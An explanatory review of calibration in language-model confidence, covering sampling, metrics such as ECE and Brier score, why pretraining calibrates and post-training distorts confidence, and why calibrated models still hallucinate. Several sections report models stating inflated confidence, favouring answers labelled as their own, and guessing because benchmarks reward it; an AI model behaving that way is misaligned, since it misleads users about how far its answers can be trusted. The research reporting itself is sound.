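# Probabilistic and context-dependent truth in language-model outputs: calibration and user trust

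## What it means for a model's answer to be true and its confidence calibrated

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. When a user asks about a medicine or a court case, the program answers in plain declarative sentences, and the false ones usually read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Readers who can't spot hallucinations by their style would be helped by a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. The usual standard for such a score is calibration, which means that confidence matches how often the answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct.

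Developers build these models in two stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next and nothing else, which yields a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, by means of example answers and of reinforcement learning, a method that makes an output more likely if it earns a high reward. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point to a difference between the stages that bears on everything to do with confidence. The first stage fits a whole distribution: the model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs in the text. Rewards attach to single outputs, and taken alone they would be highest if the model put all its probability on the best-rewarded output. (Developers add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, so in practice it doesn't go all the way.)

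### From a prompt to an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to answer, and it often holds more than the user typed: hidden instructions, earlier conversation, documents that a search tool has fetched. From the prompt the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

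$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 0.869, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 0.453.

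The software samples a token by laying the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and drawing a pseudo-random number. A number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, while 0.70 falls in the next interval and escalates the case. Many systems first discard the least likely tokens and rescale the rest. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats. Since each token depends on the earlier ones, two runs of the same question can differ from the first word and end with different answers.

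The same prompt often gets different answers even when sampling is turned off. At temperature 0, most systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how one prompt can still yield different tokens depending on whether the machine processes it alone or in a batch with others. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 when computed from left to right, but 0.1 when the subtraction is done first. The order in which a server adds depends partly on how many requests are in the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. The scores for one person's prompt therefore shift slightly, which can change the token chosen when two are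 nearly tied.

Answers may also differ because the search tool fetched a different page or the provider updated the model overnight. Two differing answers are therefore weak evidence of anything until someone has checked that the prompt and settings were the same. Getting the same answer ten times with greedy decoding isn't evidence that the answer is true either, because greedy decoding is supposed to produce the same answer each time.

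### The string, the answer and the truth

The phrase "the probability the model gives to its answer" can mean any of three quantities, and much confusion in this field comes from switching between them.

The probability of an exact string is the one the machinery supplies directly. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, it is the product of the next-token probabilities:

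$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product must include the probability of a final symbol that marks the end of the text, as in the definition in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026). Without that symbol, the probability of "Paris" would also include that of every longer text that begins with "Paris".

The probability of an answer is the sum over all the strings that express it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of France's capital, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Writing $a$ for the meaning:

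$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ means } a} p(y \mid x)$$

A model's most probable string can be wrong even when its most probable answer is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone asks for the capital of Australia and a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30, "Canberra" 0.25, "It's Canberra" 0.20 and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 0.15. "Sydney" is the most probable string, but the three strings that answer Canberra total 0.60. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, which studied multiple-choice tests, where a correct option such as "computer" can lose probability to "PC", a wording that isn't on the list. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition cannot change which option wins as long as the strings outside the list hold less probability than the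 gap between the top two options. If the options here are "Sydney" and "Canberra", the gap is 0.05 and the two longer phrasings alone hold 0.35, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

Nobody can compute the sum in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ strings of just twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Researchers instead estimate it by asking the model the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to do the grouping. The share of samples with the most common meaning is the semantic confidence. Grouping is easy when the answers are capital cities, but it quickly gets harder. Wagner and Abend, for example, ask whether "probably heads" belongs with "heads" when the question is about a coin toss.

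Another probability is the probability that the answer is true, which concerns the world. Wagner and Abend use the example of a coin weighted towards heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates written text will output "heads" about as often as writers do in such passages, which reflects their habits as well as the coin. A model that gets credit for correctly guessing the outcome should output "heads" every time, because it will then be right in 60% of tosses. If it randomly guessed heads 60% of the time and tails 40%, it would be right in only 52%. The best guesser's answer probability for heads is therefore 1, although the probability that the coin lands heads is 0.6.

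Text is also a skewed record of the world. Writers mention a banana's colour when it is green but not when it is yellow. And based on the survey figures that Wagner and Abend use, a model that reproduced the spread of American opinion on the Earth's shape would say the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten.

They conclude that reading an answer's probability as a confidence is a category error, and that anyone who wants a probability of truth should have the model state one in its text. This seems right as a point about definitions, because nothing in the sampling procedure forces the probability of an answer to equal the probability that it is true. But the two can still agree. Anyone can check a number between 0 and 1 against outcomes, whatever its origin, and the semantic confidence of base models is often well calibrated because of how developers train them.

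Unlike the result of a coin toss, the capital of Australia is a settled fact, so a confidence of 0.8 in "Canberra" describes incomplete knowledge rather than a chance event. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and they call uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove aleatoric. Checking this one fact can't show whether the correct confidence was 0.8 or 0.7. The number can be tested only across many answers given with the same confidence.

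### Measuring the match

Calibration, stated exactly, requires that for every confidence level $c$ in use,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Testing calibration requires a confidence and a verdict on correctness for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that existing tests readily provide the verdict when an answer is short or checkable, because evaluators can compare it with a reference answer or run the program the model wrote. A page of prose with a dozen claims has no single verdict. The confidence may come from token probabilities or from what the model states ("I am 80% sure"). These can differ for the same answer, so a claim that a model "is well calibrated" means little unless it specifies which one was used.

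The commonest summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the bins are drawn, because overconfident and underconfident groups in the same bin cancel each other out. It also depends on which confidence scores are binned. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten equal bins and includes the model's confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question, while many other evaluations include only its confidence in the option it chose. ECE figures from the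 two procedures are not comparable.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. It helps to know how many answers each point represents, since a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few.

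The Brier score needs no bins. Glenn Brier published it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and it is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and on average the lowest score goes to confidences that equal the true frequencies.

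A user would also care a good deal about discrimination, which is whether a model's confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Calibration does not measure this. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a model can discriminate well even when all its confidences are far too high.

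### One hundred answers

Take a model that answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of those are correct, an accuracy of 75%. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 22 are correct, or 55%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

On a reliability diagram both points, (0.9, 0.75) and (0.6, 0.55), lie below the diagonal.

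If we replace the confidence of all 100 answers with 67%, calibration is perfect because 67 of them are correct. The plot has a single point on the diagonal, and the ECE is 0. But the confidence no longer shows which answers are more likely to be correct. It would be better to lower 90% to 75% and 60% to 55%, which also removes the calibration error but keeps the two groups distinct.

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
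|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 0.11 | 0.226 | 0.61 |
| 67% for all | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |
| 75% for 60 answers, 55% for 40 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.61 |

The uninformative 67% gets a slightly better Brier score than the original confidences (0.2211 against 0.2260, where lower is better). Compared with that constant, the original confidences lower the score by 0.0096 by separating an easier group from a harder one (discrimination), but the gaps between confidence and accuracy (miscalibration) raise it by 0.0145.

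For some purposes, the original confidences are still more useful than a uniform 67%. One is deciding when the system should abstain, or decline to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". If it abstains whenever its original confidence is below 70%, it gives 60 answers, of which 75% are correct, up from 67%. It also withholds 22 correct answers. With a confidence of 67% on every answer, the same rule would make it withhold all 100.

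### Calibration belongs to a set of questions

The constant 67% was perfectly calibrated on the hundred questions together. It is eight points too low on the 60 easier questions, where accuracy is 75%, and twelve points too high on the 40 harder ones. These errors cancel in the pooled set because 60 × 8 equals 40 × 12, but they no longer cancel if the proportions change. With 20 easier questions and 80 harder ones, accuracy falls to 59% and the same model is overconfident by eight points.

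The repaired confidences of 75% and 55% would still be calibrated after that change, because they match the accuracy within each group. They wouldn't be calibrated in a subject where the answers given at 75% are correct only half the time. Nakkiran and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, which calls a model calibrated with respect to a particular distribution of questions, so the same model may be miscalibrated on another. Calibration can also depend on the prompt, since a model that is well calibrated on average can be overconfident on some kinds of prompt and underconfident on others.

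A single statement has no calibration, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy over a set of answers. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" answers a question that could be grouped with others about capitals, others about Australia or others that take one line to answer, and a model's accuracy at a given confidence may differ between these groups. If the model gave the statement 67% confidence and it is true, that doesn't show the 67% was too low. A user who sees that figure beside the answer learns, at best, how often similar answers were correct on the questions an evaluator tested, and still has to judge whether this question resembles them.

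## How training creates calibrated confidence and then distorts it

OpenAI reported in March 2023 that post-training had reduced GPT-4's calibration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes reliability diagrams for the model before and after post-training, both based on the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Confidence here is the probability the model gave to each answer letter (A, B, C or D) as its next token. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model's matched much less closely.

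GPT-4 kept its knowledge through post-training. Its base and post-trained versions scored equally well on average in the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, and the post-trained version did far better on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. OpenAI couldn't simply have released the base model, because it needed careful prompting to answer questions at all.

This result comes from an old model and an easy case. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, and training adjusts token probabilities directly, so good calibration there is not very surprising. A model that answers in its own words spreads the probability of each answer over many strings, and nothing in the training procedure refers to what those strings mean. If the model's semantic confidence, meaning its confidence in an answer however it is worded, is also calibrated, that needs a separate explanation.

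### Why predicting text can calibrate meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that begins with the training loss. For a prompt $x$ and the text $y$ that really followed it, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The training loss is small when the model gave the real text a high probability. If a base model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a group of questions, but its most common answer is right only 60% of the time, the loss can be reduced. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that an easy way to do this is to lower the probability of every string that expresses the top answer whenever the semantic confidence is 70%.

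A little arithmetic shows the size of the gain. Multiply the probability of each string in the top answer by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3. The top answer now has a total of 0.60 and everything else has 0.40. On the 60% of questions where the top answer is right, the loss rises by ln(7/6), about 0.154. On the other 40% it falls by ln(4/3), about 0.288. The average change is

$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

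If a model is 70% confident in predictions that are right 60% of the time, it can lower its loss by reducing its confidence to 60%. Moving away from 60% in either direction would raise the loss. An underconfident model can likewise lower its loss by raising its confidence to match its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version of this. For any way of grouping strings into answers and any set of questions, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its loss can't be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of its top answer by an amount that depends only on the model's semantic confidence in that answer. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when such adjustments would reduce its loss only slightly. Both results are mathematical and hold even for an untrained model.

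The next step is a conjecture that a base model has already picked up every such gain that was easy for it to learn during training. The best support is a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues. They proved, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can barely improve the best-fitting network from a slightly larger family. Real training isn't guaranteed to find that network. Still, the assumption is fairly modest, since it requires only that no easy improvement remains, and developers do watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it begins to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues contrast this with image classifiers, whose developers often train past that point because they care about the number of errors. Some of these classifiers are severely overconfident.

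That leaves the question of when an adjustment is easy to learn. The difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time. It can't turn down "all answers that mean Paris" in one go, and has to begin with the first word, which may be "It's" whether the answer turns out to be Paris or Rome. Suppose that $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes a particular token next. The adjustment then multiplies the probability of that token by

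$$(1 - g) + g\,e^{\tau}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In the example above $e^{\tau}$ is 9/14, or about 0.64. A token that always leads to the top answer gets the factor 0.64, one that never leads there gets 1, and "It's" gets something in between.

The model therefore needs $g$, meaning it has to predict its own answer before writing it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these probabilities are available at each point, a small circuit on top of the model can compute the adjustment. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but it is again a conjecture that training would learn it.

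To meet this requirement, a model only has to predict which answers it is likely to give, not which answer is right. Its confidence can therefore be well calibrated even on subjects where it is often wrong. But the argument does depend on the test questions resembling the training text, and on the reference answers being the kind that usually follow such questions. If writers mostly repeat a misconception, a model that has matched their text will give the misconception a high probability. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception.

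### Tests on open models

The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately but may not be when they reason step by step, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its final answer until it has finished the working. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained with reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out.

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models ranged from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Two of the four datasets were mathematical: one contained school word problems and the other mostly competition problems. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contained factual questions, and SimpleQA's are deliberately hard. Each prompt included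 five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and counted how many shared the most common meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The style of the answer made little difference, as one would expect if meaning matters more than wording. Model size also made little difference to calibration. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated too, though they got many more questions wrong. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so size may affect semantic confidence and letter probabilities differently.

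Reasoning broke the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them underconfident, which is less expected than overconfidence. Suppose that 60% of the sampled solutions reach the right number and the rest each reach a different wrong number. The most common answer is then almost always right, but the semantic confidence is only 60%. Something close to this happened on the school word problems. The 60% is too low as a confidence in the most common answer, but it is fair for the single sampled solution a user sees, which is right 60% of the time in this example.

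Post-trained models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually towards overconfidence. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, one with additional training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and one with the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one a judge preferred. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't, but the result comes from versions of a single base model.

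Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition that a model can predict its own answer. They added a small set of trainable weights to a base model and trained it to output, straight after the question, the distribution of final answers that the original model would have given. This training needs no answer key. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 in three answer styles, all on school mathematics, and the configurations that learned to predict their answers well were also the well-calibrated ones. The step-by-step configurations and the smallest model answering in sentences did poorly on both. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the 15 points come from one model family and a simple split between reasoning and not reasoning would explain most of the pattern. The experiments support the argument as a whole, but the results would look much the same if base models were calibrated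 for a partly different reason.

### The cost of post-training in six open models

A chatbot's model has gone through post-training, and its software also wraps each message in a chat format that marks whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Researchers had always tested post-trained models in that format, so the format, rather than post-training, might have distorted the models' confidence.

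Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They took six open models whose base versions are also public and tested them on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base model with plain text, the post-trained model with the same plain text, and the post-trained model in its chat format. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer letter, as in the GPT-4 diagrams.

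| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain text | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% → 74% |

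Calibration error (ECE) rose in every row at both steps. Post-training added 0.131 on average and the chat format another 0.027, so the format is a minor part of the problem. Accuracy also rose, by about five percentage points over both steps.

Models differ so much that "post-training harms calibration" is a poor guide to any particular one. Llama 3.1 70B in its chat format is about as well calibrated as the base version of Gemma 3 27B. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42, which is what a model completely certain of every answer would get at that accuracy. (This assumes the score covers only the option the model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a score over all four options, but they report a Brier score of 0.416 for the same model, which isn't possible at that accuracy if all four count equally.) After post-training, the smaller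 model in each family was the worse calibrated one, which hadn't been true of the base versions.

### Higher confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

The chat format also affects a model's stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model a question with an answer already filled in and asked for its confidence in that answer. They put the answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They tested all four answer options, right and wrong, in both positions.

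All six models gave higher confidence to answers in the assistant's message than to answers in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was read from the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". Calibration was also worse for answers in the assistant's message, by similar amounts. The four options for each question exclude one another, so their confidences should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the options were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's message.

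Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. It runs against sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which on its own would raise confidence in answers the user supplied. In their interpretation, the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since otherwise it would have given a different one. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers had inserted it, and three of the four options were wrong.

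In the percentage version of the test, the prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and one opens with an instruction to answer while the other presents a question with its answer. Some of the difference in results might come from the wording. This matters little for a practical fix, which can change the wording and position together, but it matters for explaining the difference.

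The effect also appeared in mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, but it was smaller on average and close to zero for some models, such as Qwen3 30B on school mathematics. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the MMLU test on one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and found differences of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three ways of asking.

### Why rewards produce overconfidence

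Part of the explanation needs no flaw in the rewards at all. Take a base model that divides its probability 60 to 40 between two answers, and suppose that this is perfectly calibrated. Reinforcement learning now gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $r(a)$ the average reward for answer $a$, the best compromise is

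$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p_{\text{base}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The average rewards for the two answers here are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$ (an invented figure), training multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 60% to 92%. A single sampled answer is now right in 58% of cases, up from 52%. But the leading answer is still right only 60% of the time, so the model's semantic confidence is 32 points too high. A smaller penalty would push that confidence closer to 100%.

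The rewards may also be flawed. In much post-training, the reward comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. This trains the assistant to sound confident and to give its own answers high confidence scores. They also cite Xiao and colleagues, who blame "preference collapse", in which training towards the preferred answer takes probability away from alternatives that may also be correct.

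Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that developers contribute to this distortion. Training improves what developers measure, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet shown how much each contributes. The first would apply even with a perfect checker of mathematical answers. Biased reward models should matter more in ordinary conversation, where there is no checker. Methods that optimise a reward or a preference seem to cause most of the miscalibration, but training on examples can also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues named instruction tuning and machine-written training data as the main sources of miscalibration.

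Further training doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of early versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which take images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some sets of questions about images but more often improved. The fine-tuning used example answers rather than rewards, so these results don't contradict the account based on rewards.

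Post-training may also leave most of the useful information in a model's confidence intact. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. These scores don't mean the answers were certain to be correct. But after the researchers fitted a correction from raw confidence to observed accuracy, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8% on every benchmark they used, and the average ECE across models was below 5% on most benchmarks.

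The researchers also found that rejecting the questions with low corrected confidence brought the error rate down to about the level they were aiming for. Giving every answer the same confidence could have produced a low ECE, but it couldn't have lowered the error rate this way. In these models at least, post-training had changed the scale of the confidence scores much more than their order.

### The method of training and the moment of measurement

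*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models, gives a more complicated picture of the order. The researchers trained three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems. The fine-tuned version learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The reinforcement-learning version got a reward when its final answer was correct. The distilled version wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

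Li and colleagues measure confidence by averaging $-\log p$ over the $k$ most likely next tokens. This average is high when one token has most of the probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, the average is 0.69, but if they have 0.98 and 0.02, it is 1.97, because the unlikely token contributes a large number. The measure has no upper limit and isn't a probability, so it can't be used to compute an ECE, and the property Li and colleagues call calibration is actually discrimination.

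They measured confidence at three moments. The first was before any reasoning, when they checked whether confidence at the first token separated the problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't. The distilled version did best, with an average AUROC of 0.64, against 0.59 for the starting model and 0.53 for the fine-tuned version. The reinforcement-learning version scored 0.32, worse than chance, meaning it was typically more confident at the outset on problems it then failed.

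The researchers stopped solutions mid-reasoning when confidence fell below a threshold, then measured the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy improved for all three versions, and the fine-tuned one improved most clearly on hard competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the fine-tuned version's accuracy rose from 19% to 27% when the researchers kept only 30% of the tokens.

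After the reasoning, the researchers compared a majority vote over all the solutions with a vote among the most confident tenth. The confident vote improved only the reinforcement-learning version, raising its average accuracy over four benchmarks from 57.4% to 62.8%. It lowered the fine-tuned version's accuracy by 5.4 points and the distilled version's by 5.0.

The reinforcement-learning version's confidence was the worst signal of correctness at the start of a solution and the best at the end. Li and colleagues traced this change by following confidence through the solutions. Confidence was nearly the same for correct and incorrect solutions at first, then separated once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled version, confidence started higher for correct solutions, but towards the end it was higher for incorrect ones.

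The first-token result deserves some suspicion because solutions to mathematics problems tend to open with stock phrases, and a model can be very sure of its opening words whether or not it can solve the problem. Each AIME set used here has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by more than three percentage points. All the results also come from one 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training. This is too little evidence to conclude that reinforcement learning in general ruins early confidence and improves late confidence. The safer conclusion is that a figure for the effect of reinforcement learning on confidence means little unless we know at what point in the response confidence was measured.

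### What is known about frontier models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from open models, because the comparison needs a base model and its token probabilities, and the companies with the most capable models seldom release either. These companies haven't published the comparison themselves since GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

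Outside researchers can still ask a finished model to state its confidence and check its answers. These tests can show that a model is overconfident, but not that post-training caused it. Several appeared in 2026, and three of them include versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

One model's calibration looks excellent in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), where the task was to tell real portraits from generated ones. Its average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, the worst by 29 points, but the leading models tested in July had largely closed the gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by about six points.

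*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits systems that answer questions by working through evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 100%, so its confidence could do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the relevant evidence was buried, the model gave five answers a confidence between 60% and 89%, and only one was correct, so lower confidence did at least go with lower accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean questions and mildly overconfident on the buried ones.

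The gap was far wider in mathematics research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then state a probability for each. Those probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the model settled 10.3% of the conjectures. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.092.

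Some of that gap comes from how the problems were selected. If a model overrates some problems and underrates others, the ones it picks as most promising will include a disproportionate number that it overrated. The study also contains no conjectures that the model passed over as too hard. This selection probably can't account for 51 points on its own, but it means the figure describes problems the model chose for itself and shouldn't be applied to questions that other people bring to it.

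Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol showed 0, 16 and 51 points of overconfidence in the three tests. Whether the model appears calibrated or overconfident therefore depends on which paper is cited and which questions it used.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models' stated confidence on a small private set of multiple-choice questions. It found that larger models and longer reasoning generally improved scores, but some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence isn't universal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and most of its stated probabilities were either above 80% or near 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Two models beat the human baseline, which came from a single tester.

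## Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

Calibration does not limit how many errors a model makes. A model that answers 100 hard questions with 30% confidence each and gets 30 right is perfectly calibrated, but it has also stated 70 falsehoods. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the extreme case of a model that is always wrong, always states 0% confidence, and therefore has a calibration error of zero.

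Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation of why a model with a 30% chance of being right answers instead of saying "I don't know." First, training on text forces a base model to make certain errors, even if the text contains none. Second, post-training could remove those errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. The first part is a theorem and the second is an argument about incentives, so they don't deserve equal trust.

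The article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and grew out of a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. Two of them, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, circulated an early version of the theorem in 2023 as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. That version had no prompts and no option to abstain, so it didn't cover a chatbot that can decline to answer.

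### Producing a valid answer and recognising one

The theorem formalises the idea that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible texts, which they divide into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. They also assume that the training text is free of errors, so bad data cannot explain the result.

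They then set up a classification test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items come from the training text and are therefore valid. The other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. Any language model can take this test by means of a simple rule, which labels a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and "error" if not. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of test items that the rule labels wrongly, and $\text{err}$ the share of the model's own output that is false. Then

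$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and errors, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the rule labels valid. The model outputs each such error with a probability above $1/|E|$, but that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's output errors as to the rule's mistakes on the test.

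The rule can also label a valid text as an error. Suppose it does this to 20% of real writing, and so to 10% of the test. About 20% of a calibrated model's output then also falls below the threshold. Valid texts can make up only a little of that 20%, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors, so the share of errors in the model's output is again about twice the 10% of the test that the rule mislabels.

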